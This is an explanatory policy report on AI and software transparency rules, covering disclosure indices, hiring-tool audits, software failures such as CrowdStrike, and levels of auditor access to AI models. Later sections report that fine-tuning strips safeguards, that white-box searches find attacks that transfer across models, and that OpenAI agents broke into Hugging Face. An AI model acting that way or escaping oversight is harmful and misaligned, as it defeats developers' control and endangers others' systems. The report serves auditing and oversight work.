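That fall overstates how much disclosure declined, partly because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made many of the others stricter and kept only nine as they were. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own tend to score higher. Still, some disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, although its total score remained among the highest.

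The details support the suspicion that owners publish what helps them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model is capable or was trained on the answers.

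Companies also disclosed little of the information needed to map dependencies. None gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Six, including Amazon and Meta, published no protocol for versions and withdrawals, which leaves companies that build on their models guessing when something changes. All 13 published a log of changes.

The Index gives a point to a company that says it lacks a fact and names whoever holds it, so a company can score high without having the information. IBM and Writer scored 80% and 100% on usage data, yet both say they lack key information from the businesses that run their models. These admissions are honest and useful, but a regulator would still have to ask those businesses.

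None of this measures the effect of the new laws, most of which came too late to influence the scores. Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored 11 points higher on average, but they may have been more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues see one early effect on content. Google added harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk, to its safety framework. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, helped write the Code.

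### Summaries of training data

The EU's law could change disclosure about training data more than any other kind. The companies in the Index averaged 15% for disclosing the size, languages and subject matter of their data and outsiders' access to it, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues partly blame copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to withhold this information. The AI Act now requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed the Code. A separate California law, mentioned in the introduction to the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires developers of generative AI released since 2022 to post documentation about their training data.

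The AI Office's template for the European summaries requires little detail. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), a ten-thousandfold range. They name their large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by volume. If they licensed data from publishers, they need only say so. Authors' and publishers' groups called the EU's package a missed opportunity, because a writer whose work is on a small website still can't find out whether a developer used it.

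A financial regulator would compare developers' summaries to find shared training data that a register of contracts misses. Most large models draw on much the same public web pages, so a match there proves little. Licensed and private data would set two models apart, but the template requires the least detail about them. The field on synthetic data is more promising, because a developer that trained on text from another company's model has to name that model if it is on the market, and a model trained on another's output may well inherit its errors.

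### When the company decides whether the law applies

New York City's disclosure requirement for algorithms has been in force longer than any of these laws, and researchers have studied the results. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* adds that the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

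In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says that the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and job listings. The researchers then wrote to the employers to ask for corrections. Among the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city at the time, they found 14 audits, or 5%.

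It is impossible to tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and in practice each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer that weighs an AI score equally with two other factors is exempt. So an employer with no visible audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, may have hidden the audit in a website footer, or may be ignoring the law.

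The published audits probably make hiring tools look less biased than they generally are. In most of them, the tool passed the federal government's rule of thumb for bias, although other research suggests that many hiring tools fail it. The researchers suspect that employers with bad results did not publish them. A bad audit is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the disclosure law is less risky than publishing the audit.

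The researchers would apply such laws to any tool that ranks applicants, however much the employer relies on it, and have companies file audits in one central database. A drafter could go further and require every employer above a certain size to file a one-line statement of whether it uses such a tool, so that failing to file would itself be a breach.

This problem is smaller for frontier AI laws, because few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations and those companies are well known. But the regulator still relies on the developer's own count of operations. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM and Writer published the computing power used to train their main model, and the developers believed to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

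### Who decides what outsiders see

Even a company that admits the law applies to it still writes its own account. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) made this objection to the draft AI Act in *Reclaiming transparency*. They contrast disclosure, in which outsiders see the original record, with communication, in which the owner describes a record that stays hidden. With communication, the owner controls what outsiders learn, and outsiders cannot check it. They fear that lawmakers who accept such descriptions as transparency will come to think nobody needs the record itself.

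Busuioc and colleagues were writing mainly about explanations of what an AI system does, but their objection applies at least as well to safety frameworks. The developer picks the risks, designs the test, sets the threshold and then reports that the model stayed below it. Busuioc and colleagues want owners to release more of the raw material, which leaves less room for spin. They accept that raw records are harder to read, but say that journalists, academics and campaign groups can interpret them for everyone else.

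This works better for meeting minutes than for cyber tests, because attackers could learn from a full log of a successful attack. The random samples in the Code of Practice are a sensible compromise, because they let the AI Office, but not the public, see some of the original record. However, the developer draws the samples, and the Office would learn more if it chose them itself.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend letting developers give the first account of their own safety practices. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The idea comes from *The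 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used to guide lawmaking. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The reply meets the objection only if someone does the checking, and so far the laws rely more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028 and won't review the choice of thresholds. The AI Office is better placed to check, because it can demand further information and evaluate a model itself.

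New York City has struggled to enforce Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department responsible had trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. It relied on complaints and received two in two years. Auditors placed 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and staff routed three correctly. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits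 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

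## Inspecting the code and release process of infrastructure software

A regulator who doubts a company's account of its software can ask for the original records. For infrastructure software, these include the source code, the files that turn it into a finished product, test results, the list of known faults and the procedure for sending out updates. In several of the best-documented software failures, records other than the source code would have exposed the danger sooner and taken far less time to read. Public debate still tends to focus on source code, which companies guard most closely and which some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand.

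### What an inspector can ask for

| Record | What an inspector can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Missing safety checks, improper inputs, functions the owner never mentioned | Faults that depend on data or settings kept elsewhere; whether customers run this code |
| Build and configuration files | Which code, components and settings went into the product, and who can change them | Whether the combination works |
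| Test records | Which conditions the owner tried and which it skipped | Conditions that nobody thought of |
| Defect log | Which faults the owner knew about, since when, and what it did | Faults that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| Release procedure | How many machines a bad update can reach before someone stops it | Where the fault is |

Build files matter because a vendor's build system translates source code into the program that customers run, and an attacker who controls that step can add something that the source doesn't contain. Attackers did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update, and a reviewer reading the code in SolarWinds' own repository would have found nothing wrong.

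An inspector can check that the released program matches its source code by building the program independently and comparing the result with the version customers have. The comparison works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file, bit for bit, which engineers call a "reproducible build". Many vendors' build systems don't do this, so a drafter who wants the check has to require reproducible builds.

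### How the CrowdStrike update failed

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a sensor on each of a customer's machines to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code, which go through long testing and a Microsoft certification programme. Between releases, it sends out small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new attacks without a code change.

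One of these rule files caused the outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule, for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases. All of them had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in field 21, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
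3. The first few rule files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in field 21. The program that checks rule files approved them because it also assumed 21 inputs.
5. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

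The sensor's code didn't check that a field existed before reading it. Because the sensor loads early in startup, many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by then, and it took ten days to bring about 99% of the sensors back online.

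Microsoft's certification didn't prevent this because it covered each sensor version only with the rule files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike classes rule files as "configuration data", not code. A bad rule file could crash a machine just as bad code could, but rule files went through fewer checks.

### Which disclosure would have exposed the danger

The fault was in the source code for five months before it crashed anything. A reviewer could have found it by noticing that one file listed 21 fields and another supplied 20, or by spotting the missing check, a common mistake that scanning tools look for. But the reviewer would have had to pick it out from everything else in the sensor, which CrowdStrike's own engineers had failed to do. The rule that triggered the crash didn't exist until 19 July, so the reviewer would also have had to realise that a future rule might trigger one. CrowdStrike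 has since hired two outside firms to review the code. Their job was much easier because they knew which part had failed.

Test records would have been quicker to read. A table of how many tests used a specific value in each field would have shown a zero for field 21, and an inspector could have asked about that zero without understanding the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike now tests every field of every rule type with a specific value.

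It would have been even quicker for a regulator to ask CrowdStrike whether every update went to a small share of machines first, with a wait before the rest received it. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike would have had to answer no for rule files, because it introduced staged release for them only after the outage. The regulator would have learned that any serious fault in a rule file could hit every customer at once, though not where the fault was.

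If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and stopped when they crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Releasing an update in stages also catches faults that are too rare to show up on a laboratory's few machines. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 10,000. The probability of at least one crash is about 1% among 100 test machines (1 − 0.9999^100) and 99.98% among 85,000 customers' machines, though the vendor would still have to notice eight or nine extra crashes among the ordinary ones.

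The wording of the question matters. A vendor in CrowdStrike's position could have truthfully said that it staged its software releases, because it didn't count rule files as software. The questions below are harder to evade, and are listed with the answers CrowdStrike would have had to give before the outage.

| Question for the vendor | Answer before July 2024 |
|---|---|
| What can you send to customers' machines that changes how the product behaves? | New sensor versions and rule files |
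| For each kind, what share of machines gets it first, and how long do you wait? | No staged release for rule files |
| Can customers delay each kind? | Sensor versions, yes; rule files, no |
| If an update stops a machine from starting, how does the machine recover? | Someone repairs it by hand |

Security vendors reasonably object to staging because attackers move fast. Delaying a rule file by an hour leaves most customers exposed for another hour. A regulator would therefore be unwise to impose one waiting time on every vendor and every kind of update, but it can still require vendors to disclose the waits they use and justify any exceptions. CrowdStrike evidently found some delay acceptable, since it now stages its rule files and lets customers choose when to receive them.

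Releasing an update in stages doesn't help against a fault that shows no effects during the rollout. The code that attackers planted in SolarWinds' product stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and would probably have passed through every stage unnoticed. To catch deliberate sabotage of that kind, an inspector has to check the build.

### Two reviews of Toyota's code

Toyota recalled nearly eight million cars in the United States because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some critics suspected the software in the electronic throttle, which had replaced the mechanical link between pedal and engine. The American road-safety regulator asked NASA to investigate, and NASA had unrestricted access to the source code, drawings and engineers, a level of access most inspectors do not get.

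NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how the team ran several automated tools over more than 280,000 lines of code, built models of the critical functions, tested parts on simulators and examined six cars whose owners had complained. The team found no path through the software that would open the throttle wide by itself and leave no trace. NASA added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

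Michael Barr, a software engineer, reached the opposite conclusion as an expert witness for people suing Toyota over a crash in Oklahoma. He and three colleagues had access to the code for about 18 months, in a secure room and under confidentiality agreements. In his slides for the 2013 trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argues that the code had defects that could cause unintended acceleration and that the safety features meant to catch them were inadequate.

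The two reviews differed partly because NASA had relied on information that turned out to be wrong. NASA believed that the software always kept spare copies of critical values so that it could detect corrupted memory. Barr found no spare copy of the most critical value, the throttle angle that the software was about to set. Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory had hardware protection against errors, but it did not. Toyota had also said that the program used 41% of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data that can overwrite other data if it overflows, but Barr put the figure at 94%.

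NASA also never received the code for a second chip, which was meant to catch failures of the main processor. Toyota didn't have that code either, because its supplier had kept it. Barr's team eventually obtained and reviewed the code, and concluded that the chip would miss some failures.

Barr's evidence also has limits. In road tests, deliberately shutting down one software task left a car accelerating for 30 seconds before any safety feature intervened, but the tests don't show how often that task stops in ordinary driving. Barr could not identify with certainty the specific defect behind the Oklahoma crash, because the software kept no record of such errors after a restart. The jury sided with the plaintiffs, but NASA's complaint figures are evidence against a software cause, since complaints rose with publicity and did not rise consistently as Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.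 Barr makes a strong case that NASA's reassurance rested on bad information, but a weaker one that software caused the accidents.

An inspector can avoid some of NASA's difficulties by measuring the most important facts instead of accepting the owner's figures, and by stating in the report which facts came from the owner. A disclosure duty should also cover suppliers' code, and other experts need a way to check the review. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. The errors that Barr describes became known only because crash victims sued.

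### What road tests and an error log revealed

Volkswagen's diesel fraud came to light through road tests, not through reading code. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The group expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted to hold them up as an example. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. A BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

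Regulators pressed Volkswagen to explain itself for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but new measurements showed that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with regulators threatening to withhold approval of its next models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on the test.

American law already required carmakers to disclose this kind of software in their applications for approval, but Volkswagen lied by leaving it out. A code review might have found it, but the reviewers would have had to search an engine controller's software without knowing what to look for. The road test cost less than $100,000 and required no help from Volkswagen.

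A regulator could check a vendor's claims about staged release in a similar way, by installing the product on a hundred ordinary machines in different places and recording when each one receives each update. If the vendor sends updates to 1% of machines first, about one machine in the hundred should get each update early. If all hundred have every new file within minutes, the vendor isn't staging its releases. The regulator wouldn't need the source code, but it would have to stop the vendor from recognising its machines.

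A list of known faults was the crucial evidence in the lawsuit over Horizon, the computer system that the British Post Office installed in all its branches in 2000 to run counter services and accounts. Horizon often showed shortfalls that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, could not explain. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The judge recounts in Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, that when 555 subpostmasters sued, the Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause of the shortfalls.

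Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, kept a Known Error Log, in which its support staff recorded the symptoms of faults they identified and what to do about them, so that colleagues could recognise a fault when another branch called. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. Once the subpostmasters' expert had the log and the related support tickets, the expert could match unexplained shortfalls with faults that Fujitsu's own staff had recorded. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years in which they affected branches. The court found for the subpostmasters. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), an analysis by the subpostmasters' barristers, reports that the court found numerous problems with Horizon.

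The code would have been much less useful than the log to someone accused in 2003. Fraser calls Horizon extraordinarily complicated even for a computer system, because the Post Office kept adding services for hundreds of client organisations. Fujitsu had also changed the code many times, so a reviewer would first have had to reconstruct the version that ran in the accused person's branch in the relevant month. A log entry, by contrast, gave a date and a symptom and was evidence that the operator knew of the problem. Code review still had some value. In 1998, before the national launch, an internal team harshly criticised part of Horizon's code, but outsiders didn't see the team's report and the company decided against rewriting the code.

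The parties also disputed whether Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied this, but the judge found that Fujitsu could. A record of who held which access rights, and of each time they used them, would have settled the question years earlier.

Horizon also shows why it matters who has the duty to disclose. The Post Office made the accusations, but Fujitsu held the records, and one side issue at trial was whether Fujitsu's charges for audit data had discouraged the Post Office from requesting it. A drafter should place the duty on whoever operates the system and prohibit per-request fees in contracts. The law also has to require companies to keep a defect log. According to Barr, Toyota had no bug-tracking system for its throttle software, so a demand for its log would have produced nothing.

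### Why no procedure can check every program

No inspection tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it can ever crash. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

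The proof builds on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For crashes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect crash-checker exists.
2. Take any program P and any input. Write a new program, Q, that runs P on that input inside a sealed environment, so that nothing P does can crash Q. If P ever stops, Q then crashes on purpose.
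3. Q crashes if P stops, and otherwise it never does.
4. The crash-checker's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P stops. No procedure can reveal that for every P, so the crash-checker cannot exist.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, which someone could in principle check one by one, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Even counting only whether each of the 24 tasks in the Camry's throttle software was running or dead gives 2^24, or nearly 17 million, combinations. Barr notes that the outcome also depends on what the car and its driver are doing at the time.

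The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it doesn't prevent an inspector from checking a particular program. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 11 person-years. At that rate, a proof for Toyota's 280,000 lines would have taken about 350 person-years, though tools have improved since.

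A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting any program it can't prove safe. The Linux kernel's verifier does this with small programs that security products and other tools load into the kernel. Among other things, it must prove that a program will not read memory it shouldn't. It also rejects some harmless programs, which their programmers then have to rewrite.

Finding CrowdStrike's fault required much less than this, only a comparison of 21 with 20. By the end of the day of the outage, CrowdStrike had written an automatic check for the mismatch and used it to confirm that no other rule type had the same problem. Most practical tools likewise look for certain kinds of mistake. NASA's team used several on Toyota's code and recommended that others do the same, because no single technique reliably catches every weakness, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *NHTSA-NASA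 Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles* (2011).

### What X's published code left out

According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of the code that chooses posts for its users. X isn't infrastructure software, but its releases are a useful test of how much outsiders can learn when a company publishes code.

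The first release, in 2023, included a label called "author_is_republican". Many readers took it as evidence of bias, but the code didn't show what the company did with the label (Fortune, 2023). Such a discovery is inconclusive, according to Yoo's *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024), because a variable that looks improper may be there to correct a bias in the data, and a program without that variable can still discriminate through something that correlates with it. People also disagree about how the 2023 code treated posts by X's owner, Elon Musk. An expert quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* says the code revealed a preference for his posts. The newsletter post *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes only a tag that collects usage statistics.

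Solomon Messing, a researcher who examined Twitter's 2023 release, considered it authentic but heavily redacted (Messing, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*). It included some of the numbers used to score posts, such as a reply counting as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counting as much as 75. When X published new code in January 2026, it withheld these numbers "for security reasons". By then X had replaced its hand-written scoring rules with an AI model that predicts how each user will react to each post, and it published neither the model nor the training data. A researcher who wanted to simulate the platform told Engadget that the release had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

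In May 2026, X added a small demonstration model, which outsiders could run, and code that showed how it calculates a post's score:

score = sum over 19 actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that the user takes it)

The actions include liking a post, sharing it and marking it "not interested". X still withheld the weights, and without them a reader can't use the formula to work out which of two posts will rank higher. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". For post B, the chances are 5% and zero. If a like adds 0.708 points and a "not interested" subtracts 5, A ranks higher, with 0.066 points to B's 0.035. If a "not interested" subtracts 55.72 points, A scores only 0.015 and B ranks higher.

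The values 0.708 and 55.72 are real. X published its weights in August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders can now follow changes they couldn't see before. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a rejection rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in the latest version, which changed 211 files and added 15,000 lines. If one user with an AI model can keep up with this, a regulator could do the same with an infrastructure vendor's updates.

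Mick also found that X had written code to penalize posts that push people to reply, but could not confirm that the penalty was active because one switch was missing from the public code. Rules that require a company to disclose its code should therefore also cover its live settings.

Readers also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Musk promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the published code matches the running system. Technical proofs of which program ran could be stronger evidence than a reviewer's visit.

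Even a perfect match would not explain the most important part, which is how the full-size model arrives at the probabilities in the formula. X has not published that model's internal weights. Someone who knows exactly how many points a like is worth still can't work out from the code why the model expects a particular user to like a particular post.

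## Testing AI models whose code does not explain them

If X published its recommendation model's weights, readers would get a huge file of unlabelled numbers. The code that runs a modern AI model would not help them much. It converts the input into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers and turns the result into an output. It contains nothing specific to loans or viruses, so how the model handles a loan application depends on the weights, which come from training.

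A toy lending program shows the difference. Suppose that this is all of its code:

score = a × income in thousands + b × years at current address; approve if the score is above 50

Ann earns 60,000 and moved last month. Bob earns 40,000 and has lived in the same house for ten years. If a is 1 and b is 0, Ann scores 60 and Bob 40, so only Ann gets a loan. If a is 0.5 and b is 5, Ann scores 30 and Bob 70, so only Bob does. The code is the same in both cases. An inspector who had a and b could at least see how much income and years at the current address count toward the score. But a large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any has a meaning that simple.

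A model's training data can explain its behavior better than its code can. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admission decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier decisions had too. An examiner with the records of those decisions could have traced the bias back to them.

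In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated. Google was largely right about source code if the goal is to predict how a model behaves, but that doesn't show inputs and outputs are enough, because a developer also has the weights, the model's internal activity, the training data and its own test results.

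### The model and the system people use

A bank's customers use a deployed AI system, which combines a model with written instructions, tools such as access to account records, filters that block some questions or answers, and an interface. An operator can change any of these additions in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. If a bank gives its chatbot a tool for making payments, a mistake that used to produce a wrong sentence can now send money to the wrong person.

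Filters make test results especially hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of test questions, and a filter catches 95% of those answers. Customers then see dangerous answers to 0.1% of the questions. An examiner testing from outside would get the same result from a safer model that has no filter and gives dangerous answers to 0.1% of the questions. But the first system depends on its filter. If the operator loosens the filter so that it catches only half of the dangerous answers, the rate rises tenfold, to 1%.

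Casper and colleagues point out that outside testers can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. A regulator therefore needs test results with the filters on and off, plus a record of the instructions, tools and settings used in each test. Proving that customers get the tested version is a separate technical problem.

Several companies may have to supply this information. The developer controls the weights, while a bank or its software vendor often writes the instructions and connects the tools. A bank's chatbot can still perform badly when the developer's model tests well, and a good result for one bank's chatbot is little evidence about the chatbots at the other nineteen banks that use the same model.

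### What each level of access shows

The table sets out what an examiner can learn from each kind of access. It draws mainly on Casper and colleagues.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What this can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | That a failure exists, and how common it is under the tested conditions | Failures on other inputs; which component caused a failure |
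| Outputs with probabilities | Also see how likely the alternatives were | How close the model came to a different answer | Why it came close |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether safeguards survive adaptation; whether the model lacks a harmful ability or only withholds it | Abilities that this training didn't bring out |
| White-box | Examine weights and internal activity, and compute with them | Weaknesses that guesswork would miss; some of the information the model holds | A full account of its reasoning |
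| Training data and development records | Read what the developer used, tried and found | Where a fault came from; what the developer knew | What the model does in a new situation |
| Staff and internal systems | Question engineers and watch procedures at work | Whether the company follows its written rules | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Experts don't agree on what to call these levels. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as "grey-box" access, or limited access to a model's internals. A law that simply requires "grey-box access" would invite a dispute over whether the examiner may train the model, so it's safer to list what the examiner may do.

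*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Testing with this access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and is easy to repeat. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the examiner tests the system that customers use, under the conditions they use it in.

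An examiner who can see a language model's probabilities may need far fewer tests to find a rare response. The model writes one word fragment at a time, usually by drawing at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. For example, a model might begin its answer to a dangerous question with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with an offer to help 0.1% of the time. An examiner who sees only the text would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the offer at least once, while one who sees the probabilities needs only one attempt. The 0.1% applies only to that question, though, and an answer that starts helpfully may still turn out harmless.

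Many customers fine-tune the shared models they buy. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safeguards. So a developer's test results may not hold for a version that a bank has trained on its own records. An examiner can check by fine-tuning the model as a bank would and repeating the tests.

With white-box access, an examiner can also search for failures systematically. A computer can use the weights to calculate which small changes to an input would most push the model towards a bad output, and repeat the calculation until the model fails. An examiner without the weights has to guess which changes to try. The advantage is smaller for language models, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixels can. Casper and colleagues accept that attacks written by people are among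 the most effective against language models, but they value white-box searches partly because these find a different kind of attack, often strings of text that look meaningless to a human.

Casper and colleagues also report that researchers developed attacks on an open model, whose weights they could examine, and that some of these became the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Competing companies made those two models, so a bank that kept one as a backup for the other might have been exposed to the same attack on both. Both models are now obsolete, but a regulator can still test whether a single attack defeats both a bank's main model and its backup.

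According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside examiners often have only black-box access to a model, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence. They want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, a rule that would be easy to write into law.

### Examiners inside the company

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators much the same access to training, testing and deployment as their own employees have. Apollo, which tests AI models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some risks. It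 gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, long before any release test would have taken place. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The assessments would first cover how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what those agents may access, and whether its models pursue the goals they should. The case for deeper access comes from a fairly small group of people. Stephen Casper co-wrote the GovAI paper, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote Casper's. Apollo also stands to gain work from such assessments. Their reasoning is still sound,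 because questioning a chatbot cannot show whether anyone reads the company's alarms.

OpenAI has begun by giving outside assessors less than full access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will work inside the company for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo and three other assessors, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

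Being on site doesn't guarantee investigators access to the model. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, but they could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to see whether that detail mattered. A drafter can prevent this by requiring developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let investigators run it.

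Evaluators also need rules to protect their independence. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. The signatories also ask companies to bring in several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

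These assessments mostly concern models that might escape their developers' control. A financial supervisor would also want to know how the developer of a model that twenty banks use releases updates, and how quickly it can reverse them. An evaluator with access to staff could find out both in a day or two.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose an examiner puts 10,000 questions to an AI system and finds no failures. If the system fails on a proportion p of questions, and each test is independent of the others, the probability of n clean tests in a row is:

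P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)^n

The examiner wants the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce this result. By convention, "plausibly" means with a probability of at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. A service that people use 100 million times a day could fail 30,000 times a day and still be within the bound.

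| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
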